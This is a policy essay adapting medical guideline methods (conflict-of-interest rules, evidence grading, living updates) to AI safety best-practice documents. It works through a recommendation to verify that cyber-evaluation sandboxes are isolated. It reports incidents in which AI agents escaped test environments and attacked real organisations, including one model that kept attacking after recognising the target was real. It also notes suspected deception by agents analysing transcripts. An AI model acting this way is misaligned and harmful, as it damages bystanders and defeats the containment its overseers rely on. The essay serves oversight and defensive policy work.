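Donated access is a more difficult case. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* page discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens, the units in which they charge for use. A rule that barred everyone with free access from voting would exclude many of the people who have tested the models most closely. An evaluator that can spend its tokens only on an agreed test has nothing extra when the test ends. General computing credits are closer to money,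 because they pay for work the recipient would otherwise have to fund. A company could stop either kind of donation after an unwelcome vote, so it should commit to a fixed period of access before the panel starts.

This kind of rule is hard to apply to people's public positions. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. Almost everyone who works on AI safety has an opinion about how dangerous AI is. Balance is the better remedy, as it is for medical specialists' opinions, so a panel should include both people who think current precautions are excessive and people who think they are inadequate.

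Checking declarations of interest would be harder than in American medicine, because AI has no equivalent of the Open Payments database. AI developers could fill much of this gap by publishing their grants, contracts and donated credits to outside researchers. They already have this information and could release it with little effort.

### Votes on a 12-member panel

Consider a hypothetical panel that tries to include everyone with relevant knowledge.

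| Member | Number | Direct financial conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees of three AI developers | 3 | Yes |
| Former employee who kept shares | 1 | Yes |
| Evaluator whose firm has a contract with an AI developer | 1 | Yes |
| Academic with a company grant | 1 | Yes |
| Evaluator at a non-profit, with access for agreed tests only | 1 | No |
| Academic without company funding | 1 | No |
| Methodologists, one of whom chairs | 2 | No |
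| Security engineer from an organisation that an AI agent attacked | 1 | No |
| Civil society advocate | 1 | No |

Six of the 12 members have a conflict of interest, so the panel fails the Institute of Medicine's requirement that members with conflicts be a minority. It could comply by replacing the academic who has a company grant with one who doesn't. The next table shows the separate effects of that change and a no-vote rule if a recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes.

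| Rule | Members with conflicts | Voters | Votes needed | Power of members with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 | 12 | 8 | They can block alone, or pass a recommendation with two others. |
| Minority rule | 5 | 12 | 8 | They can block alone, or pass a recommendation with three others. |
| No-vote rule | 6 | 6 | 4 | None |
| Both, with at most four conflicts | 4 | 8 | 6 | None |

The minority rule changes very little. Suppose the panel proposes that companies let outsiders examine their AI agents during training. If all seven members without conflicts vote for it and the five with conflicts vote against it, the proposal fails with 58% of the vote. Employees of rival companies might not vote together on every question, but they share an interest in avoiding expensive obligations.

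On the original panel, the no-vote rule leaves only six voters, and the reliability of a group's judgements probably falls quickly below about that number. None of the six has recently built a large model, so engineers might dismiss the result.

The last row is therefore the best arrangement of the four. To reach it, the guideline body would replace two members: the academic who has the grant and one of the current employees. It could appoint an academic without company funding and an engineer who has left an AI developer and owns no shares in one. Eight members would then vote, including one with practical experience of building the systems, and the four with conflicts would advise.

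Recusal by topic, which is usual in medicine, works less well for AI safety. Most recommendations affect the costs or legal exposure of every large AI developer, so a developer's current employee would have to withdraw from nearly all of them. Appointing employees as advisers from the start would be simpler and more honest.

### Whether anyone competent is free of conflicts

The finding about computer science faculty counts people who had *ever* received an award or held a job, even someone who had a small grant ten years ago. It therefore gives less support than it seems to for the objection that the people who understand the most capable models all work for AI developers or depend on them. A panel that considered only the current year and the previous three, as the Network's declaration form does, would find more people eligible.

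The European AI Office had a rule against financial interests and still found 13 experts to lead the drafting of its Code of Practice, though outsiders can't fully check how strictly it applied the rule. Government institutes that test AI models are another source of candidates, since AI developers don't pay their staff.

The objection is stronger for recent knowledge. Methods for training and testing models change quickly, and an engineer who left a company two years ago may not know how it now monitors its agents. The longer someone has been gone, the more independent but less useful they become. This is a reason to include current employees as advisers, but not to give them votes.

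Even if company advisers cannot vote, they may mention only what suits their employers. Balancing them is also harder than in medicine, because rival AI developers may all prefer rules that cost less to follow. The panel should ask each company the same written questions, and a methodologist without conflicts of interest should compare the answers with reports from embedded evaluators.

Companies may also refuse to lend staff to a panel that gives them no vote. But they would have a reason to cooperate if auditors were going to use the finished document, because an impractical recommendation could cost them money. Several laws and agreements from 2026 make it more likely that auditors will use such documents.

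### Laws and pledges that create a demand for agreed practice

Illinois has gone furthest with Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* reports that from 2028 these companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. Independent auditors must check compliance every year. The state receives the full audit reports and the public sees redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

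The audits test whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with undemanding rules could pass easily. A credible best-practice document would give readers something to compare those rules with. An auditor or journalist could then ask why a framework omits a measure that an independent panel strongly recommends.

It would also meet part of TechNet's complaint about missing standards. In response to doubts about the audits, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already carry them out. His reply doesn't settle what auditors should count as good practice, and without an agreed document, two auditors could judge the same vague commitment differently.

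California regulates auditors but does not require companies to have an audit. The table, based on Mondaq's account, summarises the state's two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A compulsory register of auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law | A voluntary, state-approved status called "independent verification organisation" |
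| Main condition | Auditors must have no interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not evaluate their own earlier work. | Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing ways to measure them. |
| Link to agreed practice | Each auditor's written procedure must refer to applicable standards, such as those from ISO (an international standards body) or NIST. | Organisations must report each year on their standards, methods and relevant funding. |
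| Next step | From 2029, nobody may carry out these audits in California without registering. | The state must publish its criteria by 1 May 2027. |

SB 813 also gives companies a reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Lawyers can't yet tell how much protection that offers. Courts sometimes treat a medical guideline as the standard of care, and an AI best-practice document that auditors relied on could carry similar weight in court.

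The White House accord creates demand for best-practice documents but has no legal force. President Trump and six AI companies signed it in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

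That promise could produce a document quickly, but the companies would write it, and outsiders want them to write it least of all. The Illinois law refers to "industry practices", and if the companies' own text is the only one available, auditors will probably use it. The embedded evaluators face a related problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them and, as Stanciuc notes, no standards yet determine what they may see or must report. An independent panel could usefully start by writing those standards, since at least two companies and several evaluators now need them.

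### Who could host the work

Four kinds of organisation could appoint the panel and publish its advice. The table weighs them against the needs of engineers and outsiders.

| Host | Existing example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Frontier Model Forum | Direct access to engineers and current practice | Companies would be writing their own rules. |
| Government institutes | The international network of AI institutes | Public funding and independence from AI developers | Governments can change the priorities or stop the work. |
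| Standards organisation | ISO and its partner IEC | A settled procedure that laws already recognise | The advice may be too general to follow. |
| Independent non-profit | AVERI | Freedom to choose its own panel and rules | It needs money and has no official authority. |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* series already includes a report on how the Forum's member companies use outside assessments. Such reports are valuable evidence of what companies do and find feasible, but they can't show outsiders that current practice is good enough, because the members would be judging themselves.

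Governments have begun to cooperate on guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 it published a best-practice document that stresses the importance of third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). A project backed by ten governments is less likely to be abandoned than a project backed by one. But the network's priorities have already changed once since it started in November 2024. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it shifted its focus to the science of evaluation.

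Standards organisations offer stable documents, but with less detail. NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* describes a plan for NIST to write a first draft and hand it to the formal standards process, where NIST would then have no more influence than a typical contributor. Because testing methods are changing so fast, NIST doesn't expect the draft to recommend specific ones. An engineer could use such a standard to plan a testing programme, but would need another source to decide which tests to run.

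A non-profit could give more specific advice and revise it sooner. OpenAI alumni founded AVERI to set standards for audits of AI models, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Its founder, Miles Brundage, and colleagues at 27 other institutions have published eight principles for audits, including independence, rigour and access to information. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions that its staff have also contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Both organisations have the expertise to help with a best-practice document. If either hosted one, it would have to disclose any shares its leaders still hold in AI companies and leave votes on outside evaluation to people who don't provide it.

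An independent non-profit seems the best host, provided it does no evaluation work itself. The government institutes could supply evidence reviews, and the Frontier Model Forum could collect companies' comments on drafts. A standards organisation could adopt a recommendation once it had lasted through a revision or two. No organisation has set up this arrangement.

### Who could pay

The cost should be manageable. An average American medical guideline cost $200,000 in 2003. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for its own research and evaluations. Even if an AI safety document cost $1 million, that would be less than 2% of those commitments.

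Independent funding is harder to find. When Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither yet existed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund for outside assessments. AI companies would contribute to it, and the Frontier Model Forum's founding members would provide the first money.

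The same fund could pay for best-practice documents. Pooling prevents any one company from punishing a panel by withdrawing its support, but all the contributors might still prefer lenient advice. They should therefore pay several years' contributions in advance to trustees with no ties to them, and should have no say over topics, panel members or text. Foundations and governments could add enough money for the host to survive if the companies left.

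### Who could enforce the rules

In medicine, journals and guideline libraries put some pressure on panels to meet standards, though often after the panel has finished. California could act earlier, when it publishes its criteria for verification organisations, by requiring applicants to rely on documents whose authors had disclosed their interests, searched for evidence systematically and answered public comments. Companies and auditors would then know the conditions before a panel began work. Illinois could give its auditors similar instructions.

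Gatekeepers should check how the panel worked but leave the substance of the advice to it. Otherwise, the state would in effect be writing the document. Gatekeepers should also accept more than one document that meets the conditions, because a single approved text would give its host a monopoly and make mistakes harder to correct.

There isn't much time before the first Illinois audits. The European Code took 345 days from the call for participants to publication. A panel that started in January 2027 and worked at the same pace would finish in December, a few weeks before the audit requirement takes effect.

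## Working one AI safety recommendation through the standards

Suppose an independent panel begins with one recommendation: before a cyber-capability evaluation of a tool-using model, someone outside the evaluation team should check that the test environment cannot reach real systems, and record the result. A cyber-capability evaluation measures how well a model can break into computers. Developers often switch off some safeguards for these tests to see the model's full ability. The test environment is then the main protection for everyone else, and several environments failed in 2026.

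### The question and the cases

The panel would first put the question in PICO form. The population is evaluations in which a model can run programs and send data over a network. The intervention is the outside check, and the comparison is leaving the setup to the evaluation team and its contractors. The outcomes are unauthorised access to real systems, delay, and loss of realism. Realism matters because an unrealistic evaluation may lead a company to underestimate a model and release it with weak safeguards.

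The fullest published count comes from Anthropic, which reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, had left a connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the models' access.

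Meta gave a similar explanation for its own incident, attributing it to a misconfiguration by Irregular (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta would not tell NPR (2026) what else its model did. Google confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026).

OpenAI's technical report describes a different failure. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service and breached Hugging Face. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains that AISI has no such barrier because it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10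 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

| Case | State of the environment | Would the check have caught the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Probably. Anthropic lists validating internet access among the steps that would have helped. |
| Meta | Open by mistake | Probably, if the check had covered the contractor's equipment |
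| Google | Run by Irregular | Possibly, if the cause was the same as in Irregular's other tests |
| OpenAI | No direct connection, but an indirect way out | Not with a simple connection test, and perhaps not with a thorough one |
| AISI | Open on purpose | No, because AISI already knew about the connection |

These five cases aren't all independent observations. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to one evaluation scenario, in which the target company's invented name matched a real web domain. Irregular argues that the incidents disclosed are therefore not materially separate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a "shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic's three incidents also involved three different scenarios.

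The panel should count the shared scenario once when estimating how often environments fail, because one mistake led to all the incidents in it. It should count every organisation that a model got into when estimating how much harm the failures do.

An outside investigation of the OpenAI case, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, so the panel can't use their report to judge whether an outside check would have helped.

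### Rating the certainty of the evidence

These disclosures are case reports, and most come from the organisations whose tests went wrong. The table applies GRADE's reasons to the claim that an outside check prevents unauthorised access.

| Reason | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Low, because there are no randomized trials. Case reports also lack a comparison group. |
| Risk of bias | Very serious. Companies described their own failures and judged with hindsight what would have prevented them. |
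| Inconsistency | The panel can't assess it, because no study estimates the effect. |
| Indirectness | Serious. No case tested an outside check. |
| Imprecision | Serious. There were few incidents, and several came from one contractor's environments. |
| Publication bias | Likely. Companies that never reviewed their records have nothing to disclose. |
| Large effect | None shown |
| Result | Very low certainty |

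The evidence on delay and realism is no better, since it consists mostly of Irregular's description of its own work.

Comparing AISI's results with Anthropic's wouldn't justify raising the rating. Under GRADE, a panel can raise a rating by two levels for a relative risk above 5, and AISI's open environment had unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of runs, about 1,900 times the rate of incidents in Anthropic's review. But the two organisations used different tasks and counted different things. AISI counted unsanctioned actions, while Anthropic counted cases in which a model got into a real system. The runs Anthropic reviewed also presumably include many in properly sealed environments. Even a fair comparison of open and sealed environments wouldn't show whether an outside check makes sealing more reliable.

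The case reports do show that the hazard is real. As with bleeding after a colonoscopy, this doesn't require a comparison group, because a company's test model can't enter a stranger's database unless somebody runs the test. Closing a connection also clearly prevents attacks over that connection. Nobody knows how often an outsider would find a connection that the team had missed, or whether the company would then stop the test.

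OpenAI's experience gives some reason for doubt about the second point. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were misusing an internal service, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs before the breach. A checker who finds a problem but can't stop the evaluation may achieve little.

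AI developers could measure the first point with a small experiment. They would plant a harmless route to a decoy system in some test environments, randomly assign each environment to the evaluation team or an outsider to check, and count how many planted routes each finds. A few dozen environments would be enough to reveal a large difference, and the work might take only weeks.

### Weighing harm avoided against cost and delay

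Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to test a model and runs at least thousands of simulations in that time. If the check took one person a full day, it could lengthen the work by a third to a half. But much of the check could happen before the model arrives, because the environment already exists by then.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one for every 47,000 runs, so a set of 5,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of an incident. With one check per set, a company would need about 19 checks to prevent one incident if checks prevented half of them, or about 94 if they prevented a tenth. Both fractions are assumptions, and another company's incident rate could be very different.

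Even 94 days of one person's time seems reasonable compared with the disruption to the developers. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations when it found the problem, while OpenAI shut down a whole family of research models and rebuilt part of its infrastructure. The organisations that the models broke into also had losses, and they had no say in whether anyone checked the environment, so the panel should give their losses at least as much weight as the AI developer's lost time. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal containment requirements. One letter doesn't measure public opinion, but it suggests that people outside the industry may tolerate less risk than people inside it.

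Loss of realism is the more serious drawback. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it could make a model look safer than it is. The recommendation should therefore allow connections that the AI developer has chosen and listed. A team might also watch its logs less carefully after a passed check, so the panel should say that the check doesn't replace monitoring.

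### Strong, weak or good practice

The panel would need one of GRADE's exceptions to make a strong recommendation on such weak evidence. The closest exception covers recommendations against an option that has a modest benefit but might cause catastrophic harm. Running an unchecked evaluation saves about a day, and with a more capable model it might damage a hospital or a power grid. But none of the disclosed incidents was on that scale. The argument also depends on rewording "do the check" as "don't skip the check", and a panel that did the same with other precautions could soon fill a document with strong recommendations that have little evidence behind them, since almost any precaution can be reworded this way.

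A weak recommendation would reflect the evidence better. It would also allow for a small company that has nobody suitable outside the evaluation team. But AI developers in a hurry, who may need the check most, could treat it as optional, and auditors shouldn't penalise a company for declining it.

The case for a good practice statement is that hardly anyone would defend running a supposedly sealed test without confirming that it is sealed. It would belong in the group that Dewidar and colleagues base on essential principles and procedures. But a sensible engineer could object to requiring an outsider, because the evaluation team knows the environment best and a newcomer with only a day for the check might miss an indirect route that the team would have found.

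The panel should therefore split the recommendation. Checking the environment and recording the result can be a good practice statement, which AI developers should read as a strong recommendation. Having an outsider do the check should be a weak recommendation, with its very low certainty stated beside it. If the experiment with planted routes showed that outsiders find many more of them, the panel could make the second part a strong recommendation.

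### A vague version and an auditable one

A vague version would be "Developers should ensure that evaluation environments are appropriately isolated." Anthropic could have claimed to comply with this the whole time its models were reaching the internet, because it believed the environments were isolated.

An auditable version has two parts:

> **Good practice statement:** Before each cyber-capability evaluation that is supposed to be isolated, the AI developer tests the routes by which the model could reach outside systems, including those through shared services and contractors' equipment. It closes every route it finds, except those to destinations on a written list. Before the first run, it records the date, the routes tested, the method, the results and the name of the person responsible. **Weak recommendation, very low certainty:** We suggest that the tester has no part in designing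 or running the evaluation, and has the authority to stop it from starting.

An auditor can compare the list of evaluations a company ran with its dated records, and report what share had a complete record before the first run. The record can't prove that the environment has no other route to real systems. OpenAI's agents used a flaw that nobody at the company knew about, so a certificate saying that the environment "cannot reach real systems" would have been false even if the signer had been careful. A list of what the checker tested is a weaker claim, but it is more useful to an investigator if something later goes wrong.

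The words "before each" are important. OpenAI fixed the first flaws and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way to reach the internet. Irregular now also wants to revalidate environments before every run, partly because someone may register a web domain that matches an invented name.

The statement doesn't cover tests that need the open internet, like AISI's. Those should have their own recommendation, probably on live monitoring and clear limits for the model. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they were not allowed to do online.

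### Who would have to abstain

Only the eight members of the 12-member panel without direct financial conflicts vote, so the AI developers' employees and the evaluator with a company contract would already be advisers. Irregular's staff should give evidence but not vote, because the recommendation would change their work and their firm ran the environments in several of the cases. CyberScoop reports that Irregular has tested unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its interest extends beyond one customer.

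One or two of the eight voters would also have to abstain on the weak recommendation. The evaluator from a non-profit should abstain because AI developers might hire the non-profit as the outside checker. The security engineer should too if the organisation that was attacked sells evaluations to AI developers or plans to. In that case, the engineer should also abstain on the good practice statement, since the organisation's customers would have to carry it out.

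If both abstained, six people would vote on the weak recommendation, and a two-thirds rule would require four of them to agree. Six is a small group, so the panel should appoint alternates who can replace members for a single vote. Any member who works at AISI should also leave the room while the others assess AISI's incident.

### Reviewing evidence that the public can't see

The best evidence on these incidents is in transcripts and network records. Publishing all of it could help attackers or identify victims. Anthropic, for example, planned to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the affected organisations. But if the panel relied on evidence that no outsider had seen, readers would have to take each company's word for what happened.

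The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is one example of how to manage this. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working with about 1,300 transcripts and talking to nine researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms of the agreement. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators also disclosed that they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

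A guideline panel would need more independence than this investigation had. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and the investigators couldn't run the main model involved. The three investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in the agents' work and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

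For this recommendation, the panel could appoint three cleared reviewers with no ties to the companies, including a security specialist and a methodologist. To be cleared, a reviewer would sign a confidentiality agreement, or hold a government security clearance if the evidence required one. The panel would set the reviewers' questions, and they would read the full records on the company's premises. Two of them would separately rate the certainty of the evidence and report any disagreement. If they used an AI model to search the records, it should come from a company not involved in the incident, and they should check a random sample of its work by hand.

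The reviewers would then prepare a redacted evidence table for the voters and the public. Each row would describe one incident:

- whether the environment was supposed to be sealed, and whether anyone had checked it
- the general type of failure
- how many runs the company reviewed and how many were affected
- how many outside organisations the model reached, and whether the company told them

The table would leave out victims' names and technical details of the attack. For each gap, it would give a reason, such as security or a trade secret, and say whether the reviewers think the missing information could change the rating. The panel should accept security reasons more readily than commercial ones. OpenAI withheld some quantities from the METR report as intellectual property, whereas Anthropic published the number of runs it had reviewed. If a company won't disclose how many runs it reviewed,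 the panel should treat that number as missing evidence.

Anyone could comment on the draft and the redacted table, and the panel would publish its replies in a log, as it would for any other document. Comments that describe an unfixed weakness would instead go through a secure channel, and the public log would include only the type of commenter, the panel's decision and a general reason. The panel could add the rest once the weakness no longer exists.

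All of this takes time to negotiate, and a company in the middle of an incident has little to spare. Irregular suggests agreeing in advance on a framework for sharing transcripts. The panel should ask for such agreements when it starts work, before it knows which company will need one.

### Keeping the recommendation current

Medicine has two ways to give advice faster than an ordinary guideline. For a rapid guideline, the panel narrows the scope and simplifies the review to answer an urgent question sooner, but the result can go out of date like any other guideline. In a living guideline, the panel keeps searching for evidence and changes individual recommendations when necessary, without waiting to revise the whole document. Lima and colleagues draw examples from two living guidelines, the World Health Organization's on drugs for COVID-19 and the Australian and New Zealand one on stroke.

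An AI safety panel should combine the two approaches. It could publish the worked recommendation as rapid guidance within a few months, then maintain it as a living recommendation. This would need a permanent staff to run the searches and convene the panel. Frequent changes could annoy the engineers who have to follow them, so the panel should issue a new version only when the required action, the strength or the certainty changes.

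Updating must include withdrawing advice. Doctors once promoted activated protein C for septic shock, but later research showed that it didn't reduce deaths and caused more bleeding. The environment check could also turn out to be useless, or newer models could make it less necessary. In Anthropic's incidents, the oldest of the three models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped, though Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Irregular thinks stronger models could instead get past safeguards that would be enough today.

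The panel should search for new evidence every three months, as Johnston and colleagues favoured for cancer guidelines, and hold a full review six months after publication. The recommendation should expire after 12 months unless the panel renews it. Any of these events should prompt an earlier review:

- a model reaches real systems from an environment that had passed the check
- a study compares outside checks with checks by the evaluation team
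- a new model finds a route that earlier models had missed in the same environment
- companies report that the check delays urgent tests or hides dangerous abilities
- evaluators agree on new standards for internet access, which Irregular plans to discuss in a white paper

The first event matters most because it would be the first direct evidence that the check can fail. AI developers would have to say in their disclosures whether anyone had checked the environment, and they could do so using the record in the good practice statement.

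### A minimum checklist

The following proposed checklist extends the procedure to a whole AI safety best-practice document. The second column gives the medical source for each item, where "Institute" means the Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards and "Network" means the Guidelines International Network.

| Minimum standard for the document | Medical source |
|---|---|
| 1. It states its questions, the organisations it applies to and the outcomes it considered. | Network component on scope; GRADE's question format |
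| 2. It names the panel's members, their employers and their expertise, and includes methodologists and people whom AI failures could harm. | Institute standard 3; AGREE II items 4 and 5 |
| 3. Members declared their interests before appointment and updated them, and readers can see the declarations. | Institute standard 2.1; Network principles 3 to 5 |
| 4. Nobody with a direct financial conflict chaired the panel or voted on a recommendation. | Institute standard 2.4; Network principle 8 |
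| 5. It names its funders, who had no say in the content. | Institute standards 1 and 2.4; AGREE II item 22 |
| 6. The panel set its voting rule and quorum before starting, and reports the votes and abstentions. | Network component on the decision process, extended to publishing votes |
| 7. The panel searched systematically for evidence, including incident reports, and publishes its search. | Institute standard 4; AGREE II item 7 |
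| 8. It rates the certainty of the evidence for each important outcome and gives reasons. | Institute standard 5; GRADE |
| 9. It rates the strength of each recommendation separately, names any exception used and labels good practice statements. | Institute standard 5; GRADE |
| 10. Each recommendation states who should do what and when, and an auditor can check every strong one. | Institute standard 6 |
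| 11. Outside experts and the public saw a draft, and the panel publishes its replies to their comments. | Institute standard 7, extended to publishing the replies |
| 12. Independent reviewers examined any confidential evidence, and the document marks and explains each redaction. | Adapted from Institute standards 1 and 7 |
| 13. It gives the dates of publication, the last search and the next review, and lists the events that would prompt an earlier one. | Institute standard 8; AGREE II item 14 |
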